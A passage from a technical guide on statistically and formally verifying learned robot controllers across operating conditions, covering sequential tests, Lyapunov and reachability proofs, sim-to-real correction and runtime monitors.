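With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can check the results after every episode and stop at any time, for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that allowing this can widen the interval by less than a factor of two.

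Waudby-Smith and Ramdas explain the construction as a game in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). To show that a controller fails less than 5% of the time, the evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets on success before each episode. The odds are fair if the failure rate is exactly 5% and unfavourable if it is higher. If the controller fails 5% of the time or more, the evaluator has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 units, so a controller passes at 90% confidence when the evaluator reaches 10 units.

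For example, the evaluator can design the bets for a controller that fails 1% of the time. Each success then multiplies the money by $0.99/0.95$, or about 1.042, and each failure by $0.01/0.05$, or 0.2. At a true failure rate of 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

$$0.95\times\frac{0.99}{0.95} + 0.05\times\frac{0.01}{0.05} = 1$$

If no episode fails, the controller passes after 56 episodes, compared with 45 for the fixed test. Each failure adds about 40 episodes. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% passes after about 94 episodes on average, whereas the fixed plan that was almost certain to pass such a controller needed 306.

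These bets suit a very good controller. A controller that fails 3% of the time is also safe but may never pass, because each failure cancels the gains from about 39 successes and this controller has only about 32 successes per failure. Over a long test, the evaluator's money usually shrinks. To avoid this, the evaluator can divide the initial unit among bets designed for failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, or adjust each bet to the results so far. To get an upper bound on the failure rate instead of a verdict, the evaluator plays a separate game for every possible rate and rules out each rate whose game has reached 10 units.

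*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement (2020)* describes another construction, which divides the prior probability of each possible value by its probability after the data. With pass-or-fail episodes and a prior that gives equal weight to all failure rates, a controller that never fails needs 142 episodes to pass at a 5% failure-rate threshold. The extra episodes are needed because the prior covers every possible failure rate, including ones far above the threshold.

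Robotics researchers have begun to use early stopping to compare policies. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test for pass-or-fail trials that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. *Beyond Binary Success* extends sequential comparison to scores for partial progress. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, combined such tests with a graph that passes unused risk from one comparison to the next, and ranked several policies with up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other statistically rigorous methods. An evaluator can use simulator results to set up the graph. If the simulator is misleading, more trials are needed, but the risk of error doesn't increase as long as the graph stays fixed once the trials begin.

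All three compare policies with one another, but confidence sequences also work on a map's grid points. If the evaluator gives each of 3,125 points its own sequence and divides $\delta$ among them, they can use a surrogate to choose the next point after every episode. Those runs count towards the verdict because the bounds hold regardless of how the evaluator decides when to stop. With the bets above, a point without failures needs 251 episodes instead of the 202 in the fixed plan, but the evaluator only has to run that many at the points they want to claim as safe.

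## Establishing safety across a whole range of conditions

Tests alone cannot show that a controller is safe across a whole range of conditions. The evaluator also needs a known limit on how quickly the failure probability changes as conditions change, or a proof from a mathematical model of the machine.

### Extending a test result to nearby conditions

Suppose the failure probability cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance along an axis. Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. If a test at condition $c_0$ gives an upper bound of $p_U$, then

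$$p(c) \le p_U + L\,|c - c_0|$$

and every condition within $(p^* - p_U)/L$ of $c_0$ meets the threshold.

The TRPO-Lagrangian policy that GS and colleagues trained for the point robot shows how short this distance can be. With perfect sensors, the upper bound on its failure rate was 3.3%. Its observed failure rate rose from 2.9% there to 38.9% at sensor noise of 0.05, or by 7.2 per unit of noise on average. At that slope, the claim for a 5% threshold reaches only to a noise level of

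$$\frac{0.05 - 0.0328}{7.2} \approx 0.0024$$

This is a twentieth of the way to the next grid point. It corresponds to errors of about 5 cm on a position sensor with a range of 20 metres.

Even this short reach is overstated, because 7.2 is the average slope observed between the two points, not a proven upper limit. Sampling error aside, the slope must be at least 7.2 somewhere between them, and it may be much higher in places. If the whole increase in failure rate happened within a fifth of the interval, the slope there would be 36 and the claim would extend only to about 0.0005.

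The toy machine shows how an average slope can lead to a false claim. With starts between −3 and 3, no episode fails at a growth factor of $r = 1.2$ and a third fail at $r = 1.5$, an average slope of 1.1 per unit of $r$. But the failure rate stays at zero until $r = 1.33$, then starts to climb at a slope of 3. If an evaluator tested at $r = 1.33$, got an upper bound of 1% and used the average slope, they would claim that the machine meets a 5% threshold up to $r = 1.366$, where it actually fails in 8.9% of episodes. With the true maximum slope of 3, they would claim this only up to $r = 1.343$, just inside the real boundary of 1.35.

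We can calculate the limit of 3 only because we know the toy machine's equations. For a neural network in a simulator with collisions and friction, we usually can't calculate a useful limit, and if the controller is sealed, the evaluator has nothing to derive one from. Measuring the slope at many points doesn't establish a limit either, because the slope may be steeper between them.

Even a proven limit on how fast the failure probability changes would still leave a lot of testing when there are several axes. Suppose the failure probability changes by at most 20 percentage points across the full range of any one axis, and its upper bound at every tested point is 1%. With a 5% threshold, the margin is 4 percentage points, so each tested point covers a fifth of the range on either side, and three points are enough for one axis. With five axes, the changes can add up, so each axis gets only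 a fifth of that margin. The grid then needs 13 levels per axis, or 371,293 points.

### Proving safety with a Lyapunov function

If the machine's equations are known, the evaluator may be able to prove safety directly. The classic tool is a *Lyapunov function* $V(x)$, which gives every state a number that is lowest at the target. If the number keeps falling as the machine moves through a region, the machine moves towards the target, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

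For the toy machine, the distance $V(x) = |x|$ works. Let the policy's reading be wrong by at most $\epsilon$ at every step, in any direction. The policy pushes just hard enough to cancel the error it observes, up to its limit of 1. The distance from the target then shrinks at every step as long as

$$r\epsilon < |x| < \frac{1}{r-1}$$

When the machine is closer than $r\epsilon$ to the target, a wrong reading can push it outwards again, but never beyond $r\epsilon$. With $r = 1.5$ and reading errors of up to 0.5, the distance shrinks everywhere between 0.75 and 2. Lowering $r$ only widens this range. One short calculation therefore covers every growth factor from just above 1 to 1.5, every sequence of reading errors up to 0.5, and every start less than 2 from the target.

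A worst-case proof also gives a bound on the failure probability under random noise. If errors within the limit can never cause a failure, an episode can fail only when some error exceeds the limit:

$$p(c) \le \Pr(\text{at least one error exceeds } \epsilon)$$

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so an error can exceed any $\epsilon$, and the choice of $\epsilon$ determines how likely that is. An episode of 1,000 steps with ten sensors contains 10,000 errors. The chance that at least one exceeds four standard deviations is 47%, so a proof that covers errors only up to that size is of little use for a 5% threshold. For five standard deviations the chance is 0.6%, so a proof that covers errors up to that size meets the threshold.

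### Perception contracts and automated landing

With a camera, the size of the error depends on the light, and nobody has equations that predict what a vision network will output at dusk. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the vision system in the proof with a measured bound on its output. The vision network is the only learned part of the system, since the control law and the aircraft's equations of motion are known.

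Their method repeats three steps:

1. **Bound the vision system's output from samples.** The evaluator draws aircraft states and lighting conditions at random and records what the vision system reports. A regression gives the typical estimate $m(x)$ for each true state $x$. A second regression gives a radius $b(x)$, chosen so that a required share of the estimates lies within $b(x)$ of $m(x)$. The resulting set of permitted estimates is the *perception contract*.
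2. **Check the Lyapunov function.** A program divides the states into small cells. In each cell it computes an upper limit on the rate of change of $V$, allowing every estimate in the contract. The check passes if this limit is negative in every cell outside the target area.
3. **Shrink the range of lighting.** If the check fails, the program removes some lighting conditions, always keeping the nominal one, and returns to the first step.

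Removing the lighting conditions with large errors shrinks the radius, which makes the check easier to pass. When the check passes, the remaining conditions form the domain.

Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier to bound mean reward, also gives the number of samples. About 34,500 samples are enough to show, with 99.9% confidence, that the true share of estimates inside the contract is at most one percentage point below the measured share.

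The test case is an aircraft that starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into a position. The controller should bring the aircraft to within 3.6 metres of the planned path and keep it there. In the simulated images, the ambient light varied from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the sun's angle to the runway from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6 to 34 degrees). A second set came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with ambient light from 0.6 to 1.0 and a snow level from 0 to 0.4. In both cases, the method found an irregular domain in which the check passed.

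*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied an earlier version of the method to the same simulated lighting ranges, and its results show how such irregular shapes arise. The aircraft had to stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. After 12 rounds of shrinking, the method reached a domain that excluded much of the range with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also excluded a region with nearly normal ambient light and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, where glare hid the key points. At the same sun angles, ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6 stayed in the domain because the sun compensated for the dimness. An evaluator who varied only the ambient light, with the sun at its nominal angle, would have missed both effects.

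Simulated landings agreed with the map. None of 30 random landings inside the safe domain left the corridor, while 8 of 10 outside the domain did. The 2023 paper also studied a drone flying through a series of gates in fog and poor light. All 20 flights inside the drone's safe domain succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed.

### What the sampled error bound does to the proof

The proof in the method's second step applies only while the vision system's estimates stay inside the contract. For the landing system in 2023, only 90% of estimates had to be inside it. The 30 landings inside the domain produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6% were inside the contract, leaving about 14 per landing that the proof did not cover. All the landings succeeded, probably because an aircraft responds too slowly for a few bad estimates to matter much, but the proof doesn't establish this. The 30 successes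 alone put the average failure rate at no more than 7.4%, with 90% confidence.

The required share is also an average over the sampled states and lighting conditions, so nearly every estimate could be wrong in a small range of lighting without exceeding the permitted 10%. The method's claim therefore covers every aircraft state and every error within the contract, but it covers lighting, the quantity on the map's axes, only on average.

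Li and colleagues warn that the claim holds only if the conditions in service follow the same distribution as the samples. They also fit the contract to the same samples they used to measure what share falls inside it, which makes the contract look slightly better than it is. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring the share again on fresh samples.

A proven bound on the vision system's errors would remove these weaknesses, but it is rarely available. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) relies on the same kind of data-based check, because the vision pipeline depends on its surroundings in complex ways.

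### Forward reachability and neural-network verification

Reachability analysis follows all possible episodes at once. It begins with the set of starting states and computes a set that contains every state the machine can reach one step later, under any disturbance within given limits. It then repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets overlaps an unsafe area, no disturbance within those limits can cause a failure during the steps computed.

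*Neural-network verification* bounds the policy's output over a whole range of inputs, using the network's weights. It passes the range through the network layer by layer and replaces each nonlinear function with straight lines above and below it. The exact sets of reachable states are too complicated to store, so the software encloses them in boxes or other simple shapes. A "safe" result can be trusted for the model, but an overlap with an unsafe area may come only from the extra space in the shapes.

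That extra space can grow quickly. Suppose the toy machine has $r = 1.2$ and a state between 0.4 and 0.6. With perfect sensors, the policy cancels the error exactly, so the next state is always zero. But if the software bounds the machine's growth and the policy's push separately, the state grows to between 0.48 and 0.72 and the push lies between −0.72 and −0.48, so their sum could be anything from −0.24 to 0.24. After another step, the range is about −0.58 to 0.58. The computed range becomes 2.4 times as wide at each step, although the real state stays at zero after the first step. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early tools for closed loops often had large errors of this general kind.

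Newer tools analyse the policy and the physics together, and so track which control action belongs to which state. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes one such tool, CLIPPER. When its bounds are too loose to show whether the controller is safe, CLIPPER splits the range of a state variable, or of one neuron's input, in two and analyses each part separately.

A comparison of CLIPPER with five other tools used 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. The requirement holds in eight of the 12 problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those eight. For the remaining four problems, CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. The best of the other tools, CORA, handled eight of the 12 problems. No tool solved the 12-variable quadrotor problem or a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables, so the number of variables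 is not the only obstacle.

The largest systems CLIPPER proved safe had six variables, and its longest successful proof took over 14 minutes. It also handled a 12-variable aeroplane in 15 seconds, but that is one of the problems where the requirement does not hold. The proofs apply to a discrete-time version of each machine, which only approximates its continuous motion.

Reachability analysis can include most of the disturbances on a domain map if they are bounded. CLIPPER's model already includes a bounded push at every step. An evaluator can also add a bounded sensor error to the policy's input, treat an unknown mass as an extra state variable that never changes, and represent a delay of $n$ steps as $n$ stored commands. Each addition makes the problem larger, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes reachability analysis as suffering from "the curse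 of dimensionality". It combines the forward calculation with a backward one to try to reduce the computation.

### Working backwards from failure

A backward calculation starts with the failures and finds every state from which some allowed sequence of errors leads to one. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied this to errors in what the controller perceives. Let $\ell(x)$ measure how far state $x$ is from failure, with zero or less meaning that the machine has failed. The safety value of a starting state is the closest approach to failure under the worst errors:

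$$W(x_0) = \min_{\text{errors within limits}}\;\; \min_{0 \le t \le T}\; \ell(x_t)$$

If $W(x_0)$ is positive, a machine that starts at $x_0$ stays safe until time $T$. The software computes $W$ on a grid of states, working backward from the end of the episode.

Lin and colleagues studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second while a network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline within 20 seconds. They set limits on the network's estimation errors using a test set of simulated images. With limits wide enough to contain 99.68% of the observed errors, the aircraft was safe from its starting state. With limits widened to contain 99.7%, the worst errors could steer it off the runway. Both percentages were measured on the test images, so this guarantee is also partly statistical. The calculation took at most two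 seconds for each set of limits, which made it practical to try other control settings. Some of these remained safe at 99.7%.

In the second case, a neural network steers a lunar rover around obstacles in the dark, where the error in the estimated position grows until the rover switches on its headlights. A verification program took about 30 minutes to bound the network's steering command for every state on the grid. The unsafe region was larger than that of the planner the network had learned to imitate. Some of the increase comes from real imitation errors and some from loose bounds on the network, but the result does not show how much comes from each.

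Lin and colleagues then compared the backward calculation with random testing of the original planner. They ran 10,000 episodes from each state on the grid, with random errors within the limits, and recorded the worst result. The tests missed many unsafe states, and checking for convergence would not have revealed this because the estimates had settled after about a tenth of the runs.

The grid limits the method to machines with few state variables. At 100 points per axis, the rover's three variables need a million points, but 12 variables would need $10^{24}$. The grid does give tighter estimates of the unsafe region. On a simplified rover problem, a tool that propagates sets produced unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid's.

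### Learning the region of attraction from measurements

All these proofs assume that the equations describe the real machine. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) allows for physics that the equations leave out. It adds an unknown remainder to the known model of the motion and fits a Gaussian process to measurements of that remainder. The surrogates in the previous section used Gaussian processes to predict the failure rate, whereas this one predicts the missing physics.

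The evaluator supplies a Lyapunov function and a small region around the target that is already known to be safe. At each point on a grid of states, the Gaussian process gives an upper confidence limit $U(x)$ on the rate of change of $V$. The grid has spacing $\tau$, and the rate can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. The method accepts the largest region around the target, bounded by a constant value of $V$, in which every grid point satisfies

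$$U(x) < -L\tau$$

The margin $L\tau$ covers the states between grid points. This uses the slope argument again, but here the evaluator can calculate $L$ from the known model, the Lyapunov function and an assumed limit on how complicated the remainder is.

The method takes the next measurement where the Gaussian process has the highest uncertainty within the region already accepted. The region can therefore grow without the machine ever starting outside it. Measurements near the target also help further out, as the toy machine shows. If these measurements establish that $r$ is between 1.15 and 1.25, the machine is guaranteed to recover from any start within 4. Narrowing the range to between 1.19 and 1.21 with more measurements extends the region to about 4.8.

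The accepted region lies inside the true region of attraction with a chosen probability, provided that the smoothness assumption holds, the evaluator has a valid Lyapunov function, and measurement noise is bounded. Berkenkamp and colleagues demonstrated the method only in simulation. It finds safe starting states for one machine in one condition, so the evaluator would need to repeat it for other payloads or levels of wear to build a domain map.

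### Access, conclusions and sealed controllers

The methods differ in what the evaluator must have and in what they can conclude.

| Method | Policy weights | Model of the physics | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope limit | Usually needed to prove the limit | Needed to prove the limit | Test episodes | Failure rate below the threshold between tested points, at a stated confidence |
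| Perception contract | Not needed for the vision network, but the control law must be known | Needed | Images with known true positions | The machine settles near its target while the vision estimates stay inside the contract |
| Reachability analysis | Needed for a neural-network policy | Needed | None, unless the limits come from data | No failure before the time limit for any disturbance within the limits |
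| Learned region of attraction | The policy's behaviour must be known well enough to bound its slope | Approximate model | Measurements of the machine's motion | Safe starting states for one machine, at a stated confidence |

A customer without access to a controller's weights cannot run most of these analyses. GS and colleagues argue for black-box testing for this reason, since it still gives a bound on the failure probability that can serve as a condition of acceptance. Testing is also useful when the weights are available, because it runs the complete software in the most detailed simulator the evaluator has, whereas a proof usually covers a simplified set of equations.

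No number of random episodes supports a worst-case claim, as the rover's missed unsafe states show. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the group behind perception contracts, states, "Testing alone, however, cannot provide guarantees."

Whether the customer needs the controller's weights depends on the safety requirement. If a delivery drone is allowed to fail in 5% of flights under ordinary sensor noise, a statistical bound is enough. If tampering is a risk or a single failure could kill someone, the customer has good reason to insist on the weights. A vendor who won't share them might let an independent laboratory run the verification under a confidentiality agreement.

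Another option is to put a safety filter between the sealed controller and the motors. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) presents one that works with any controller. It estimates the true state from noisy readings, predicts what the next command will lead to, and changes the command as little as possible if the machine would otherwise break a safety limit. The guarantee requires a model of the physics and bounds on the noise and disturbances, but not the policy's weights. The filter has so far been demonstrated only on a simulated mass on a spring, which is far simpler than a drone. It guarantees only safety, and its changes to the commands could stop the controller from finishing its task. The evaluator therefore has to test the controller and filter together to map the conditions in which they complete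 the task safely.

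## Checking the map on the real machine and keeping it current

Most domain maps come from simulation, because few evaluators can crash a real machine thousands of times. Such a map relates the failure rate to noise, delay and physics, but it doesn't show where on the map the real machine lies, or how far the simulator's failure rates differ from real ones. The evaluator has to measure both on the hardware, and repeat the measurements as the machine ages.

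### Placing the machine on the map

The evaluator first measures sensor noise, actuator error and delay, using the stationary and test-stand recordings described earlier. Friction and damping are harder to measure because no instrument measures them directly. Engineers usually estimate them by running a few simple manoeuvres and adjusting the simulator's friction and damping values until it reproduces the recorded motion, a method called *system identification*. Together, these results place the machine at a point on the map, with some uncertainty.

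Chen and colleagues marked such a point for the robot arms that insert a battery into a computer mouse. From the real robot's logs, they measured an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. Both values matched the second of the four levels in their sweep, so the tests covered conditions milder and harsher than the robot's own. At 60 commands per second, the delay is five control steps, compared with zero in a nominal simulation.

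The next step is to find how far the point lies from the boundary. Take the toy machine with starts between −3 and 3 and a 5% failure threshold, and suppose measurements give a growth factor of $r = 1.25$ and a maximum push of $u_{\max} = 0.9$. It meets the threshold as long as it recovers from every start within 2.85 of the target:

$$\frac{u_{\max}}{r-1} \ge 2.85$$

If only one of them changed, $r$ could rise to 1.316 or the push could fall to 0.71 before the machine reached the boundary. But using half of each margin at the same time would also put the machine on the boundary, so margins measured along one axis at a time overstate how much combined change is safe.

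The evaluator should also allow for measurement error. If the tests show only that $r$ is between 1.22 and 1.28 and the push is between 0.85 and 0.95, the evaluator should check the worst combination, which is $r = 1.28$ with a push of 0.85. The machine then recovers from deviations of up to 0.85/0.28, or about 3.0, so every condition consistent with the measurements is inside the domain.

### Choosing the hardware runs

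The evaluator uses hardware runs to correct the simulated failure rate and to check the map's boundary. The correction needs conditions drawn at random from those the map covers. The boundary check needs conditions near the boundary's closest point, particularly in the direction wear will move the machine. The evaluator should keep the two sets of results separate, because the boundary runs are harsher than average and would distort the correction.

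Software can create many of the harsher conditions on a real machine by adding noise to a sensor reading, delaying commands in a buffer, or scaling down motor commands. These changes can only make conditions harsher, since they cannot remove the noise and delay the machine already has. The variances of independent errors add, so a sensor with a noise standard deviation of 3 cm needs added noise with a standard deviation of 4 cm to reach a total of 5 cm. As the *LIBERO-RIG* tests showed, the added noise also has to reach every component that uses the reading, not only the policy.

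Tests on the real machine are safest when they start near the nominal condition and move outward in a fixed order, with a tether or net where a crash is possible. If the evaluator writes down the order beforehand, the fixed-sequence test described earlier also applies to these runs.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Suppose the evaluator has $N$ simulated runs and $n$ pairs, each consisting of a hardware run and a simulated run under the same conditions. Write $F = 1$ for a failed run. The corrected failure rate is the simulated rate plus the average difference within the pairs:

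$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F^{\text{sim}}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F^{\text{real}}_i - F^{\text{sim}}_i\right)$$

If the simulator is too optimistic, the second term raises the estimate by the right amount on average. Statisticians call the method *prediction-powered inference*. Its precision depends on how often simulation and hardware disagree about individual runs. If they disagree in a share $D$ of the pairs, equally often in each direction, the standard error is

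$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 50 pairs, 5,000 simulated runs and a true failure rate of 10%, the 50 hardware runs alone give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.09/50}$, or 0.042. If the simulator and hardware agree on 98% of pairs, $D$ is 0.02 and the standard error falls to about 0.020, which would otherwise take 215 hardware runs. At 90% agreement, the standard error is 0.045, slightly worse than using the hardware runs alone.

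A agreement rate of 90% sounds high, but two unrelated processes that each fail 10% of the time agree on 82% of runs by chance. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, reduce the damage from a poor simulator by multiplying the simulated results by a weight. With the best weight and a correlation $\rho$ between simulated and real outcomes, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

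which is never larger than the variance from hardware alone. Here are the standard errors for the same example.

| Agreement | Correlation | Hardware only | Plain correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.89 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 95% | 0.72 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| 82% | 0 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.042 |

Even an excellent simulator may match hardware poorly on single runs. If random noise gives every run at a condition a 10% chance of failing, a perfect simulator with independent noise would match the hardware outcome only 82% of the time. The evaluator can reduce this problem by simulating each hardware run many times and using the average failure rate.

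*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* took this approach on a real robot arm with a method called SureSim. For each real starting position, the simulator ran 20 starts from the 2 cm square around it and averaged the scores. The task was to pick up and place about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and partial success earned partial credit.

With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulated objects, SureSim narrowed the 90% interval for one policy's mean score from 0.187 to 0.16. This took over 25% fewer hardware trials than reaching the same precision by hardware testing alone. For a second policy, π0, the saving was just over 20%. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for π0.

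When the researchers dropped the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim no longer beat hardware testing. The real scores now varied little, and the simulator did not predict the remaining variation. An evaluator can check for this with a small batch of pairs before running thousands of simulations. If the differences within pairs vary more than the hardware results do, the plain correction will not help.

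*Beyond Binary Success* applies the same kind of correction to fine manipulation, using 3D Gaussian splatting to build the simulated copy of each scene. Luo and colleagues also train a model to predict the real result from the simulated result and features of the scenario. This can raise the correlation, but the estimate can't reuse the pairs the model was trained on.

### Turning a corrected estimate into a pass or fail

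A small standard error does not guarantee a safe upper bound. At 98% agreement, there is a 36% chance that 50 pairs contain no disagreement. The correction then wrongly appears to have no uncertainty, as happens with the Wald bound after zero failures. SureSim avoids this with the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which gives a valid interval for any number of pairs. Luo and colleagues instead use a standard formula with an estimated variance. In tests where the true mean was approximately known, SureSim's developers found that intervals from such formulas could miss it too often as the number of simulated runs grew.

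For pass-or-fail runs, Clopper-Pearson gives a simple alternative. A hardware failure either also occurs in the paired simulation or it does not, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \Pr(\text{hardware fails and simulation succeeds})$$

Suppose 100 of 5,000 simulated runs fail. At 99% confidence, the simulated failure rate is at most about 2.5%. To stay under a 5% threshold on hardware, the share of paired runs in which the hardware fails but the simulation succeeds can then be at most 2.5%. Showing this at 91% confidence takes 96 pairs with no such failure. The 1% and 9% chances of error add up to 10%, so the overall confidence is 90%.

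If the real failure rate is 2% and the simulation reproduces three quarters of those failures, this test passes 62% of the time. A test with the same 96 hardware runs but no simulator can allow only one failure and passes 43% of the time. The simulator gives no advantage for a controller that almost never fails, because 45 hardware runs without a failure are enough to pass without it.

### A disturbance test on hardware

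Few published studies repeat a sweep on a physical machine. Liao and colleagues, described earlier, varied the scene around a real robot arm. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) instead changed the mechanics of a test bench. The bench imitates a car's powertrain, including backlash, the free play between parts that makes them knock together when the force reverses.

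They trained policies in simulation with backlash between 2.5 and 7.5 mm, then ran them without further tuning on the bench at 5 mm and 7.5 mm, the top of the training range. They compared a learned policy alone, a conventional controller alone, and a combination in which the policy corrects the conventional controller. The table gives the tracking error, averaged over five training seeds for the learned policies.

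| Controller | 5 mm | 7.5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.739 | 1.119 |
| Learned policy alone | 0.400 | 0.546 |
| Conventional controller alone | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Combination | 0.234 | 0.361 |

All the errors rose at 7.5 mm, but Yonezawa and colleagues also changed the motion the machine had to follow. Dividing by the error without any control, which also rose, roughly corrects for this. The combination's error was 32% of the uncontrolled error in both tests, so there is no sign that the extra backlash made it less effective. Two conditions are too few to locate a boundary, and the study set no failure threshold.

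The results are more useful as a check on the simulator. In simulation, the conventional controller had the lowest average error over 100 randomly drawn versions of the machine, but on the bench the combination did. The learned policy alone settled slightly off its target on the bench, which Yonezawa and colleagues attribute to friction or similar effects missing from the simulator. A map made in that simulator has no friction axis, so none of its points necessarily represents the real bench.

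### Drift after deployment

The measured point moves once the machine is in use. Propellers chip, bearings loosen, lenses collect dirt, and customers attach unplanned parcels. Yonezawa and colleagues expected the damping of their bench to have changed with age. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes slow drift from sudden change. Its example of slow drift is a delivery drone whose actuators degrade until the drone's learned model of its motion becomes dangerously inaccurate.

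Slow drifts on several axes can add up. Suppose the toy machine starts with $r = 1.25$ and a maximum push of 0.9. If the maximum push falls by 0.01 a month, the machine reaches the boundary after about 19 months. If $r$ instead rises by 0.003 a month, it takes 22 months. With both drifts together it takes only 10, so an annual inspection would come too late.

A software update can move the boundary of the safe domain, leaving a machine outside it without any physical change. New policy weights create a different controller, and even an update that doesn't change the policy can add delay or lower the control rate.

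### What a monitor can watch

Between inspections, a runtime monitor can check for signs that the machine has left its safe operating domain. Dario and colleagues sort monitors for learned perception into three groups, and a controller can use a fourth kind that compares the machine's motion with a physical model.

A *domain monitor* compares measured conditions, such as wind, payload and temperature, with the limits of the domain. Engineers can verify its simple rules, but it can't detect conditions that no sensor measures or no rule covers, or failures that happen inside the domain.

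A *training-data monitor* checks whether the inputs resemble those used in training. It can react to fog or a dirty lens without a rule for either. However, as explained earlier, this resemblance does not reliably predict whether the controller will fail.

A *model-behaviour monitor* checks the network's internal values or its outputs, for instance by testing whether the internal values resemble those from earlier correct results. Checking internal values requires access to the network. With either method, a disturbance that causes errors in the network can also cause errors in the monitor.

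A *response monitor* predicts the next state from the current state and command, and compares it with what happens. If $\hat f$ is the physical model, it watches the residual

$$e_k = x_{k+1} - \hat f(x_k, u_k)$$

This is the most direct check for worn actuators and changed dynamics, but it works badly when the machine is nearly at rest. Suppose the toy machine's growth factor has drifted from 1.25 to 1.35, which puts it outside its domain. At a distance of 0.1 from the target, the residual is only 0.01, and sensor noise can easily hide it. At a distance of 2, the residual is 0.2, but by then the machine may have little time to respond. A short deliberate manoeuvre before each mission can reveal the change earlier. The residual also doesn't identify the cause. In this machine, a sensor that always reads 0.4 too high produces the same residual as a steady push of 0.1 towards lower readings.

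### Three monitors on a landing task

Dario and colleagues compared the first three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in landing images. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, such as whether it was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away. The training-data monitor checked four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. The model-behaviour monitor checked whether values from the network's last layer lay within ranges recorded during correct detections.

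The test used 2,212 simulated images of runways that were not in the training data. Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The columns in the next table are percentages of all images, except the last, which is calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
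| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Training data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Dario and colleagues point out that the monitors complement one another, since together they catch nearly half of the errors. But they reject 41% of the images to do so. The errors they catch make up 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2%. The network is only slightly more reliable on the remaining images than on the full set. Only the model-behaviour monitor did much better than chance, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would. The domain monitor is meant to reject images from outside the declared domain, whether or not the network handles them correctly, so the errors it catches don't fully measure how well it works.

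The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. The domain monitor could not respond to the degradation because the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same. These results are for three of the 15 degradations they tried, again as percentages of all images.

| Degradation | Network errors | Caught by training-data monitor | Correct results it rejected | Caught by model-behaviour monitor | Correct results it rejected |
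|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |

Under Gaussian noise, the training-data monitor caught every error by rejecting almost every image. That is reasonable if the noise means the camera is broken, but it leaves the aircraft without a vision system. Under frosted blur, both monitors missed most of the errors. An evaluator should therefore test a monitor on the same disturbance axes as the controller and record both the errors it catches and its false alarms.

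False alarms accumulate over an episode. If a monitor raises a false alarm with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, independently, it interrupts 9.5% of thousand-step episodes. If interrupted tasks count as failures, false alarms alone push the failure rate above a 5% threshold. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false interruptions but delays the response. The final map therefore has to cover the controller, the monitor and the fallback as one system.

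### Leaving the domain

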